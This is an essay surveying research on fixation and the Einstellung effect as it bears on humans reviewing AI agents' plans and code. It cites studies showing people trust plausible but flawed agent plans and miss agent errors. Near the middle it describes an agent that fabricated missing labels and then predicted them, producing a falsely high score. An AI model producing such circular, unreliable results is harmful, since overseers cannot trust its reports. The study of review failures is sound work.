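Suppose an online shop has a page that lists a customer's past orders, and the page takes three seconds to load. A programmer asks an agent to make it faster, and the agent proposes this plan:

1. Set up a cache, a store of recent results that the program can read quickly.
2. When a customer opens the page, show the saved copy if there is one.
3. Otherwise, get the orders from the database and save the result for ten minutes.
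4. Delete the saved copy when the customer places a new order.
5. Load the page twice and check that the second load is fast.

Caching is a standard cure for slow pages, and this plan would pass its own test. But the page is slow because the database has no index on the customer number. An index works like the one in a book. Without it, the database reads all ten million orders to find the dozen that belong to one customer. One instruction fixes that:

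```
CREATE INDEX orders_by_customer ON orders (customer_id);
```

Say a page takes 0.05 seconds to load from the cache and 3 seconds without it. If a share *h* of visits find a saved copy, the average time is

0.05*h* + 3(1 − *h*) seconds.

When the cache has a copy for 80% of visits, the average is 0.64 seconds, a large improvement. But most customers look at their orders once and leave, so a more realistic share might be 10%, which gives 2.7 seconds. With the index, every visit might take about 0.06 seconds, and nobody has to maintain a cache. The database must update the index whenever an order arrives, which adds a little work.

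A careful reviewer could still approve the cache. They might notice that step 4 ignores changes made by the warehouse, so a customer could see "processing" for ten minutes after an order has shipped. They would add a step to fix this and feel, with some justification, that they had reviewed the plan properly. They would have examined the plan closely without asking why the page was slow, much as the chess players kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate.

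The reviewer may also have sensibly settled for an adequate fix. That defence is weak here, because a reviewer can use most databases to check within seconds whether a query is reading the whole table. The defence would be stronger if finding the cause took a day.

### What people do with plausible but flawed plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people judge an agent's plans for everyday tasks. They analysed data from 248 people recruited online, who each worked on six tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking flights. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. The table shows how many of those 63 trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and how often the agent then produced one.

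| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Puts two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Omits a search for the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Adds a step the agent cannot perform | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as much as the sound ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' plausibility, since the plans were clearly organized and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

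Their scoring understates how justified this trust was. They counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, but the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaws, and people trusted it about as often as it succeeded. The opposite happened with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

The currency exchange is the clearest failure. The plan combined both sides of the exchange in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step would have fixed the plan. But the success rate among participants who could edit plans was only 10% to 13%.

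Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes lowered the average quality of the three sound plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Being able to edit a plan did not, on the whole, make people better at judging whether it needed editing.

This study provides little evidence about whether a plan blocks better alternatives, because the flaws were errors in carrying out an otherwise sound approach. The agent also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. Newer agents make different mistakes, although people may judge a neat, plausible plan much the same way whichever model wrote it.

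### Plans that leave something out

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice what a plan has left out. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a plan with five planted weaknesses and told them an AI agent had written it. The plan set out how to analyse which employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether using it was related to time spent in meetings and on email. The participants had to improve the plan without help from AI.

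| Weakness in the plan | People who raised it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Drops employees who never used Copilot | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 |
| Measures use only by days active | 9 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a finding | 4 |
| Shows correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 |

The second and third weaknesses come closest to a two-solution problem. Comparing departments is reasonable, but comparing levels of seniority as well is better. The task materials listed both seniority and two alternative measures of Copilot use, so participants did not have to know about these options already, but about half did not raise them.

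These rates may be higher than in ordinary work, because the instructions were to judge whether the plan was good and improve it, which an approval button does not prompt people to do. On the other hand, some people could have noticed that seniority was missing and decided it did not matter. Nobody planned the analysis from scratch, so it is unknown how many people would have included seniority without seeing the agent's plan.

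*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) comes closest to testing this question directly. In its data analysis experiment, 48 people worked with an agent that had made choices the task left open, and the researchers varied how many alternatives people could see. Participants rarely considered alternatives unprompted, but they relied less on the AI when shown some. This fits the Einstellung effect, since people could use alternatives they had not thought to look for.

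The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people seldom consider several approaches to an analysis even when they work alone. The experiment varied the number of alternatives displayed, so it cannot show whether the agent's choice had suppressed any. Testing that would require an equivalent of Luchins's control group, people who face the same task with no suggestion.

Reviewers' own ideas and experience probably matter too. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) observed critical-care clinicians using several kinds of AI information, including recommended treatment plans. They reasoned most deeply when they already had more than one plausible plan in mind and used the AI to choose between them. But harder cases may have both brought more plans to mind and required more thought, so this does not show that having alternatives caused the deeper reasoning. The clinicians also toned down some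 AI plans that were more aggressive than their own practice. A reviewer who has never diagnosed a slow database query has no such experience to compare an agent's plan with.

One expert in the study by Ma and colleagues, a data scientist, described losing that independence. "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it," they said, and the AI's output had drawn their attention away from their original idea. This is one person's account, but it describes the AI's idea displacing the person's own, which the scores in the table cannot show.

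### Do AI suggestions narrow what people produce?

A similar problem in design is called design fixation, in which a designer sticks to a limited set of ideas. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) asked designers to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who saw AI-generated images became more fixated than those who used ordinary sources of inspiration or none. Some fixated on the AI's images instead of the example they had started with, which the paper calls "fixation displacement". The image generators of that time have since been superseded, and *Inkspire* (2025) described experiments on generative AI and design fixation as contradictory.

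*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) provides the best recent comparison for programmers. Twenty students each solved two problems with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. In each condition, one problem was algorithmic, with a limit on the time or memory the program could use, and the other was to design a small application.

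The researchers used a model to turn each solution into a list of 1,024 numbers. Solutions that work in similar ways should get similar lists, so the distance between lists measured how much the solutions varied. The researchers compared only solutions to the same problem that were at least partly correct. The average distance between algorithmic solutions was 44.9% smaller with Copilot. They found no reliable difference for the application designs.

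The narrowing may partly reflect style. Most participants let Copilot write much of their code, which could make their solutions look alike, while some of the unassisted solutions were pseudocode or plain English. The measure is meant to ignore such differences but may not do so completely. Two researchers who read the solutions and counted distinct ideas found six with Copilot and nine without for the algorithmic problems, a difference that was not significant. The 44.9% also comes from only two of the four algorithmic problems, because the others did not have enough solutions in both conditions to compare.

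Narrowing is not necessarily harmful. Across all the problems, 32 of the 40 assisted solutions were fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. If a problem has one good algorithm, people who get help should converge on it. The study does not show an Einstellung effect, because its results do not show that people accepted Copilot's method when they would otherwise have found a better one.

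The students spent less time generating ideas when they had Copilot, and two of the 20 generated none that the researchers could observe. In pilot sessions, Copilot's automatic suggestions often supplied most of a solution before people had begun to think of their own. Participants complained that this constrained them, so Saghi and colleagues turned the feature off. The main experiment therefore left out the kind of suggestion most likely to come before a person's own ideas.

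A suggestion can still influence people who have already tried to solve the problem themselves. In the JavaScript experiment by Li and colleagues, programmers tried to solve the problem alone before they saw the AI's solution, yet explanatory comments affected how much of its code they adopted. Since everyone saw an AI solution, the experiment cannot show whether those who adopted more of it gave up a better alternative.

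If AI suggestions do narrow people's choices, one reason may be that the models themselves offer a narrow range of solutions. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, compared 24 code-generating models with human programmers on problems that have several algorithmic solutions. When not asked for variety, the models captured about 31% of the diversity in the human solutions. The best method of asking for variety raised this to about 70%. Jangra and Muresan warn that too much exposure to AI code could shrink the range of algorithms programmers know. That worry is reasonable, but their figures don't measure how AI code affects the people who read it.

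### Do models reuse familiar solutions?

An agent might propose a cache because, in its training text, caching often follows a complaint about a slow page. Researchers have looked for this kind of habit by giving models well-known puzzles with a detail changed so that the usual answer is wrong. These puzzles are similar to one-solution problems.

An early example, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort clues into groups and some clues misleadingly seem to belong together. The models it tested are long out of date, but later models had the same problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. More often than not, the models did not adapt their reasoning and gave stock solutions that no longer fitted.

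Two papers from 2026 found the same kind of error in newer models. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a question about getting to a nearby car wash. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but the car has to be there. The models averaged 40% on questions like this one, which have an unstated physical requirement. The paper argues that the models know a car wash needs a car but fail to use that knowledge when the question resembles an ordinary one about distance.

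*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three. The answer changes if, for example, the host offers a switch only when the first choice was right, because then switching always loses. In the paper's own variant the contestant should also stay, but several models still recommended switching.

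In the paper's comparison of classic and altered problems, the weakest models, including GLM 5 and Grok 4, answered without first reasoning step by step. Coding agents usually reason before they act and can run tests, so they may make fewer errors of this kind. The problems were also puzzles rather than engineering tasks.

A model may fail an altered puzzle because the altered version is harder, not because the original is familiar. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests models on puzzles about what people know, using the same underlying structure in three famous stories and four newly invented ones. If researchers also altered the answer, as *PHANTOM RECALL* did, they could check whether a model solves the altered puzzle in a new story but fails it in the famous one. Using the new story would correspond to removing the smothered mate from the chessboard.

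Ma and colleagues found a more practical example. In the main part of their study, participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. When the agent got the instructions in a single prompt, it tended to make up the missing information from the other data, then predict it from that same data.

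If an agent labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then trains a model to predict that label from working hours, the model will be almost perfectly accurate, but it will only have learned the agent's own rule. The notebook looks like normal data science, with a label, a model and a high score, and that routine works well when the label records a real outcome.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of them had this error in their notebooks. None of the 11 noticed it, and four were experts by the study's measure.

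### Would the reviewer miss the same thing?

If an agent and its reviewer both favour the familiar solution, review will catch fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were unrelated. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong approach in 20% of tasks, an engineer working alone would choose the same wrong approach in 30%, and the engineer rejects a wrong plan only when they would have chosen differently. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tasks, so review will stop most of the agent's errors. If they tend to make errors on the same tasks, both could be wrong in as many as 20% of tasks, in which case review would stop none of the agent's errors.

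Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for agent plans. The 11 notebooks show people missing an error that the agent tends to make, but not whether they would have made it themselves. They may have missed it because they had little time or had not read the code closely.

The overlap probably varies a lot. Few people would walk to a car wash to have their car washed, so a human reviewer should catch that mistake easily. The altered Monty Hall problem is more worrying, because someone who remembered the famous answer might switch doors, as the models did, while someone who had never heard of the problem might well stay with the first door, which is correct. If that guess is right, an agent and its reviewer are most likely to share a blind spot where the reviewer has learned the same standard solutions, such as caching in software.

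Researchers could use the slow page to test whether an agent's plan blocks better alternatives. They would give one group of engineers the page alone and another group the page with the agent's plan to add a cache, and run the agent many times on the same task. The first group's answers would show how often engineers choose a cache unprompted, and the agent's runs would show how often it does. Repeating this over many tasks would show whether the same tasks mislead both engineers and the agent. If engineers who saw the plan found the missing index less often than the first group, the plan itself would be hindering them.

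## What breaks the fixation

When a familiar solution comes to mind, it draws a person's attention to information that makes it seem right. A remedy could weaken this first idea, move attention elsewhere or supply evidence that the idea is wrong. A warning is meant only to persuade people to keep searching.

### Warnings

Luchins told some of his participants "Don't be blind". More than half of them then found the short method of adding jars A and C, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) reports that the warning reduced the effect by about 55%. These figures could both be right. If 82% of answers would otherwise have used the long method, as among the Brooklyn students, a 55% reduction would leave 37% long and 63% short. However, in the 1950 abstract that Psychology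 Software Tools reprints, the Luchinses called their attempts to prevent or weaken the set "quite ineffective" on the whole.

Most of the chess players missed the shortest mate even though their instructions asked for it, which is a stronger prompt than Luchins's warning. One likely reason is that telling people to keep looking does not help them decide where to look. This hardly matters with three jars, because adding or subtracting two of them gives only six different amounts, and anyone who tries them all will soon reach 15 + 3. A chess position usually offers dozens of first moves, each with many replies, so a player with no better idea returns to the squares already in mind. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that finding one mate may also have made players less motivated to look for another. Both explanations would apply to a reviewer whose only instruction is to read carefully.

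The timing of a warning may matter as well. Lane and Jensen (1993), in *Einstellung*, gave 24 people a series of set problems and then an easy problem that the practised strategy could not solve. Eight people worked without interruption, an unexpected event interrupted another eight, and a message explaining the Einstellung effect interrupted the rest. People who got the message were three times as likely to solve the problem as the other two groups. With eight people in each group, that could mean six solvers against two.

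In *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test*, Wind (2013) tried explaining the effect beforehand. The 76 participants first took what looked like a reading test, in which some read a definition of the effect or a story about someone who runs into it. They then solved water-jar problems. Neither text made a significant difference, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Lane and Jensen gave their message in the middle of the task, when it was close to a hint to drop the formula. Wind's readers had to connect the text to the problems themselves, as would a programmer who had read about the effect in a company's review guidelines.

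Neroni and Crilly thought that general warnings fail because people believe the risk applies to others. They randomly assigned students recruited online to three groups. The first group solved five water-jar problems with the same long formula, then a sixth that also had a simpler solution, and was shown whether they had missed it. The second read a lecture on fixation that described the jar experiment, and had to pass a quiz on it. The control group only did arithmetic with the long formula.

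Everyone then solved letter mazes by spelling out a path of words from one corner of a grid to the other. The first six mazes required a ten-letter path. The seventh also had a six-letter path, and in the eighth only the short path worked.

| Before the mazes | People | Kept to the long path in the seventh maze | Solved the eighth maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw their own result on the jars | 36 | 72% | 33% |
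| Read a general lecture | 35 | 94% | 26% |
| Did arithmetic | 38 | 92% | 18% |

The lecture was no better than no warning. Seeing their own mistake helped people, but nearly three quarters of them still missed the shorter path. The differences on the eighth maze, which matters most for finding flaws, were not statistically significant. But the people who solved it took an average of 11 seconds if they had seen their own result on the jars and about 30 seconds otherwise.

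Neroni and Crilly excluded 59 of their 168 participants for not completing the activities properly. Participants did the mazes after the jar problems in a single session of about 40 minutes, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. A software team could copy the method by planting a flaw in a change and later showing reviewers that they had approved it. That would take less of each person's time than most training courses, but the team would have to keep the flaw out of the real product.

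### Mindfulness, stress and breaks

*Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) tested whether meditation makes people less dependent on what they have just learned. Its first experiment compared experienced meditators with people who had signed up for their first retreat. Each person solved at least six set problems with jars, then three two-solution problems and two one-solution problems. They got a "rigidity" point each time they used the long formula on the last five problems, or took more than a minute over a one-solution problem. The 12 meditators in the analysis averaged 1.17 points and the 15 beginners 2.93. People who meditate for years may differ from beginners in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that meditation caused the difference.

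The second experiment is stronger because it randomly assigned people without meditation experience to a six-week course or a waiting list. Afterwards, the 27 people in the analysis from the course scored 2.19 out of 6, compared with 3.42 for the 26 on the waiting list. Greenberg and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction, but this result would also be significant in a two-tailed test (p of about 0.04).

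The waiting list is a weak control. People who had just spent six weeks on a course about attention may have tried harder, and a course on another subject might have had the same effect. The score also combines using a long formula that works, which is harmless, and failing to find the only method that works. Greenberg and colleagues do not report the two separately, so the course may mainly have changed which correct answer people preferred.

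Neroni and Crilly used letter mazes to check beforehand that the groups were similar, because the jar problems work properly only once per person. But rigidity on the mazes barely predicted rigidity on the jars (a correlation of 0.10), so the check is weak evidence that the groups were similar. The low correlation also complicates their explanation of the result. If people who get stuck on jars are hardly more likely than others to get stuck on mazes, a mistake with jars is little evidence that someone is vulnerable on mazes. The demonstration may instead have worked by making people take the warning seriously.

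The course took about 30 hours, with seven two-hour sessions, a half-day retreat and at least 20 minutes of practice a day. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2013), in *Off with the Old*, also found that an eight-session course made people better at suppressing a task rule they had just stopped using. Both experiments had 38 people in each group, and they were probably the same people, so the second result adds little independent support. Thirty hours is a lot of time for a programmer to spend on a benefit that nobody has shown outside puzzles.

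Stress seems to have the opposite effect to meditation. Shulman describes several studies from 1950 in which psychologists upset people before or during the jar problems. Harris used abusive remarks, unsolvable problems and false reports of neurotic tendencies. His stressed participants were slower to solve the one-solution problem, but no more likely than the others to use the long formula when it worked. Christie gave people an unsolvable task, and the most frustrated of them tried the long formula more often on the problem where it failed. Stress may therefore leave people's preference for a familiar method unchanged but make the method harder to give up. If the same is true of code review, a manager who tells an anxious reviewer that they missed something might make the next review worse.

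A break might let the familiar idea fade, but the evidence is mixed. In Wiley's word puzzles, about ten minutes of other tasks helped people who knew little about baseball and hurt those who knew a lot. In Lane and Jensen's experiment, an interruption without an explanation did not help. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* (2018) tested people twice on a puzzle about joining pieces of chain into a necklace. More people solved it at the second attempt, and those who could handle real chains improved more than those who had only pen and paper. But the researchers had not taught anyone a misleading method, so the first attempts may have failed for reasons other than a mental set.

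Instructions to forget have even less support in programming, where neither they nor a new colour scheme changed the habits of JetBrains's Python developers. A break or an instruction to forget seems to work better on an idea picked up minutes ago than on one used for years. A night's sleep might therefore help a reviewer who is stuck on an agent's plan, but it probably wouldn't change the habit of one who always thinks of adding a cache.

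### Handling the problem in another way

In *Einstellung defused*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn had some people solve the jar problems with real jars at a sink and others on paper. In two experiments, the people with real jars kept to the long method significantly less. Visuospatial skill predicted how much people kept to the long method at the sink but not on paper, which suggests that handling the jars changed how they worked on the problem.

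Using real jars also changed how much work each method took. On paper, 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 takes only a few seconds longer than 15 + 3. At a sink, the long method requires filling the largest jar and pouring from it three times, while the short method requires only filling two small jars and combining them. People may have dropped the long method because it was tedious. If so, real jars would still be a useful remedy, but the result would not show that they help people who cannot see an alternative.

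According to Shulman, the Luchinses had tried the same idea in 1950 with special jars and real fluid, but the effect hardly weakened. They blamed participants' existing attitudes towards arithmetic and problem solving. The results may differ because their participants still calculated the answer before touching the jars, whereas people at the sink started pouring, but nobody has compared the two procedures directly.

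A more recent study shows why it matters that people use the objects. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* (2026) reports experiments that gave people movable matchsticks for puzzles about equations. After the first experiment failed to show the expected benefit, the researchers changed the set-up and the instructions, then built a virtual-reality version. People still made few moves, so having matchsticks to handle had not led them to solve the puzzles by moving them.

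The nearest equivalent for code is running a function and watching what it does instead of just reading it. But a reviewer who runs the payment retry only in the normal case, where no reply gets lost, will see one successful charge. As with the matchsticks, people who can experiment may still not try the experiment that matters.

### Visible failure

Feedback acts on the last step of the loop, in which using the familiar solution seems to confirm it. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* (2022) includes a version of the jar task in which people see five jars and need 14 units. The trained procedure gives 79 − 24 − 41 = 14, but 79 − 65 also gives 14. As in other two-solution problems, people who use the trained procedure get no sign that they should look further.

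Visible failure of the familiar method has the most consistent support among the remedies tested on puzzles. Chess players avoided familiar moves that were blunders. In Crooks and McNeil's study, all the students who had solved five set problems dropped the formula once it failed. Most then kept to the short method, although few had used it before.

Feedback helped less after forty set problems. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites an eye-tracking study that may explain this, in which people who never changed strategy kept attending to the elements of the standard solution.

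People can also misread a failure, as the developer with the broken environment did when he kept blaming his query. A failed test is most useful when it narrows the possible causes. "Payment test failed" might lead a reviewer to look for a typing mistake, while "customer charged three times for one order" points to the retry.

### What this suggests for reviewing agents' work

Software teams already have practices that resemble these remedies. The studies of programmers that come closest to testing them measured other things, such as how many bugs people fixed or how much they relied on an AI. In the table, "neither" means these studies show neither less fixation nor more errors found, and the times are rough estimates.

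| Practice | Closest evidence | What it shows | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task before seeing the agent's code | Li and colleagues' JavaScript experiment | Neither | As long as the task itself |
| Write down the expected behaviour first | Indirect, from puzzles | Neither | A few minutes |
| List rival causes or approaches | Alaboudi and LaToza's debugging experiment | More bugs fixed, when experimenters supplied the causes | About ten minutes |
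| Use a checklist | Indirect, from warnings | Neither | A few minutes per change |
| Write a test that the code might fail | Jar and chess problems | Less fixation in puzzles, untested in review | Minutes to hours |
| Add a second independent reviewer | None on fixation | Neither | Doubles the reviewing time |
| Ask the agent for several solutions | *Agentic Path Maps* | Less reliance on the AI | Time to read each one |

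Solving the task first should prevent an agent's suggestion from displacing a reviewer's own idea, but it can't protect reviewers from their own habits. An engineer working alone to speed up the slow page may also choose a cache, then feel reassured when the agent does the same. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, everyone tried the problem before seeing the AI's solution, so the experiment can't show whether trying first helped. Solving the task first would also be impractical for most reviews, since it removes much of the reason for using an agent.

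Writing down the expected behaviour takes less effort and may work better for flaws that depend on something outside the code. Before opening the payment function, a reviewer might write "one order never leads to more than one charge, even if the network fails", which gives them a claim to check that does not come from the retry pattern. This only works if the reviewer thinks of the claim, and one who has never dealt with payments might just write "charges the customer".

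There is better evidence for listing rival explanations, but only when someone else provides them. Alaboudi and LaToza's participants thought of few causes on their own, and fixed more bugs when the researchers supplied two. They may have improved because they were told the correct cause, rather than because they became less fixed on a wrong one. A checklist also supplies ideas, and an item such as "is it safe to repeat this request?" would direct a reviewer to the flaw in the retry. A general item such as "look for hidden assumptions" is closer to the lecture that failed in Neroni and Crilly's experiment.

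An agent can quickly suggest other approaches. Seeing alternatives made people rely less on the AI in the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment, but this helps only when the AI is wrong. The agent's suggestions may also be versions of a single idea, since Jangra and Muresan found that models' solutions were less varied than people's even when the models were asked for variety. If asked for three ways to speed up the slow page, an agent might suggest three caches. Asking for three possible reasons why the page is slow, and a quick way to check each one, would be better because a missing index is a natural answer to that question.

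A failing test is the closest match to the remedy with the best laboratory support. But someone has to think of the failure before writing the test, and an agent that overlooked repeated charges will probably leave them out of its tests too. Injecting faults automatically is one way around this. For every call to an outside service, the test program could simulate a refusal, a delay and a success whose reply gets lost, so nobody would have to suspect the retry in particular. Setting this up might take a team days, but each new change would then need little extra work.

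As with an agent and its reviewer, the value of a second reviewer depends on how often both miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all flaws. If every flaw is equally easy to miss and the reviewers work independently, both will miss 25%. But suppose half the flaws lie in familiar patterns, where each reviewer misses 80%, and each misses 20% of the rest. Both will then miss 64% of the flaws in familiar patterns and 4% of the others, or 34% overall. The second reviewer helps least with the flaws that familiarity hides, unless they have different experience. For the payment function, a colleague who once had to refund duplicate charges would probably be a better choice than another Python expert.
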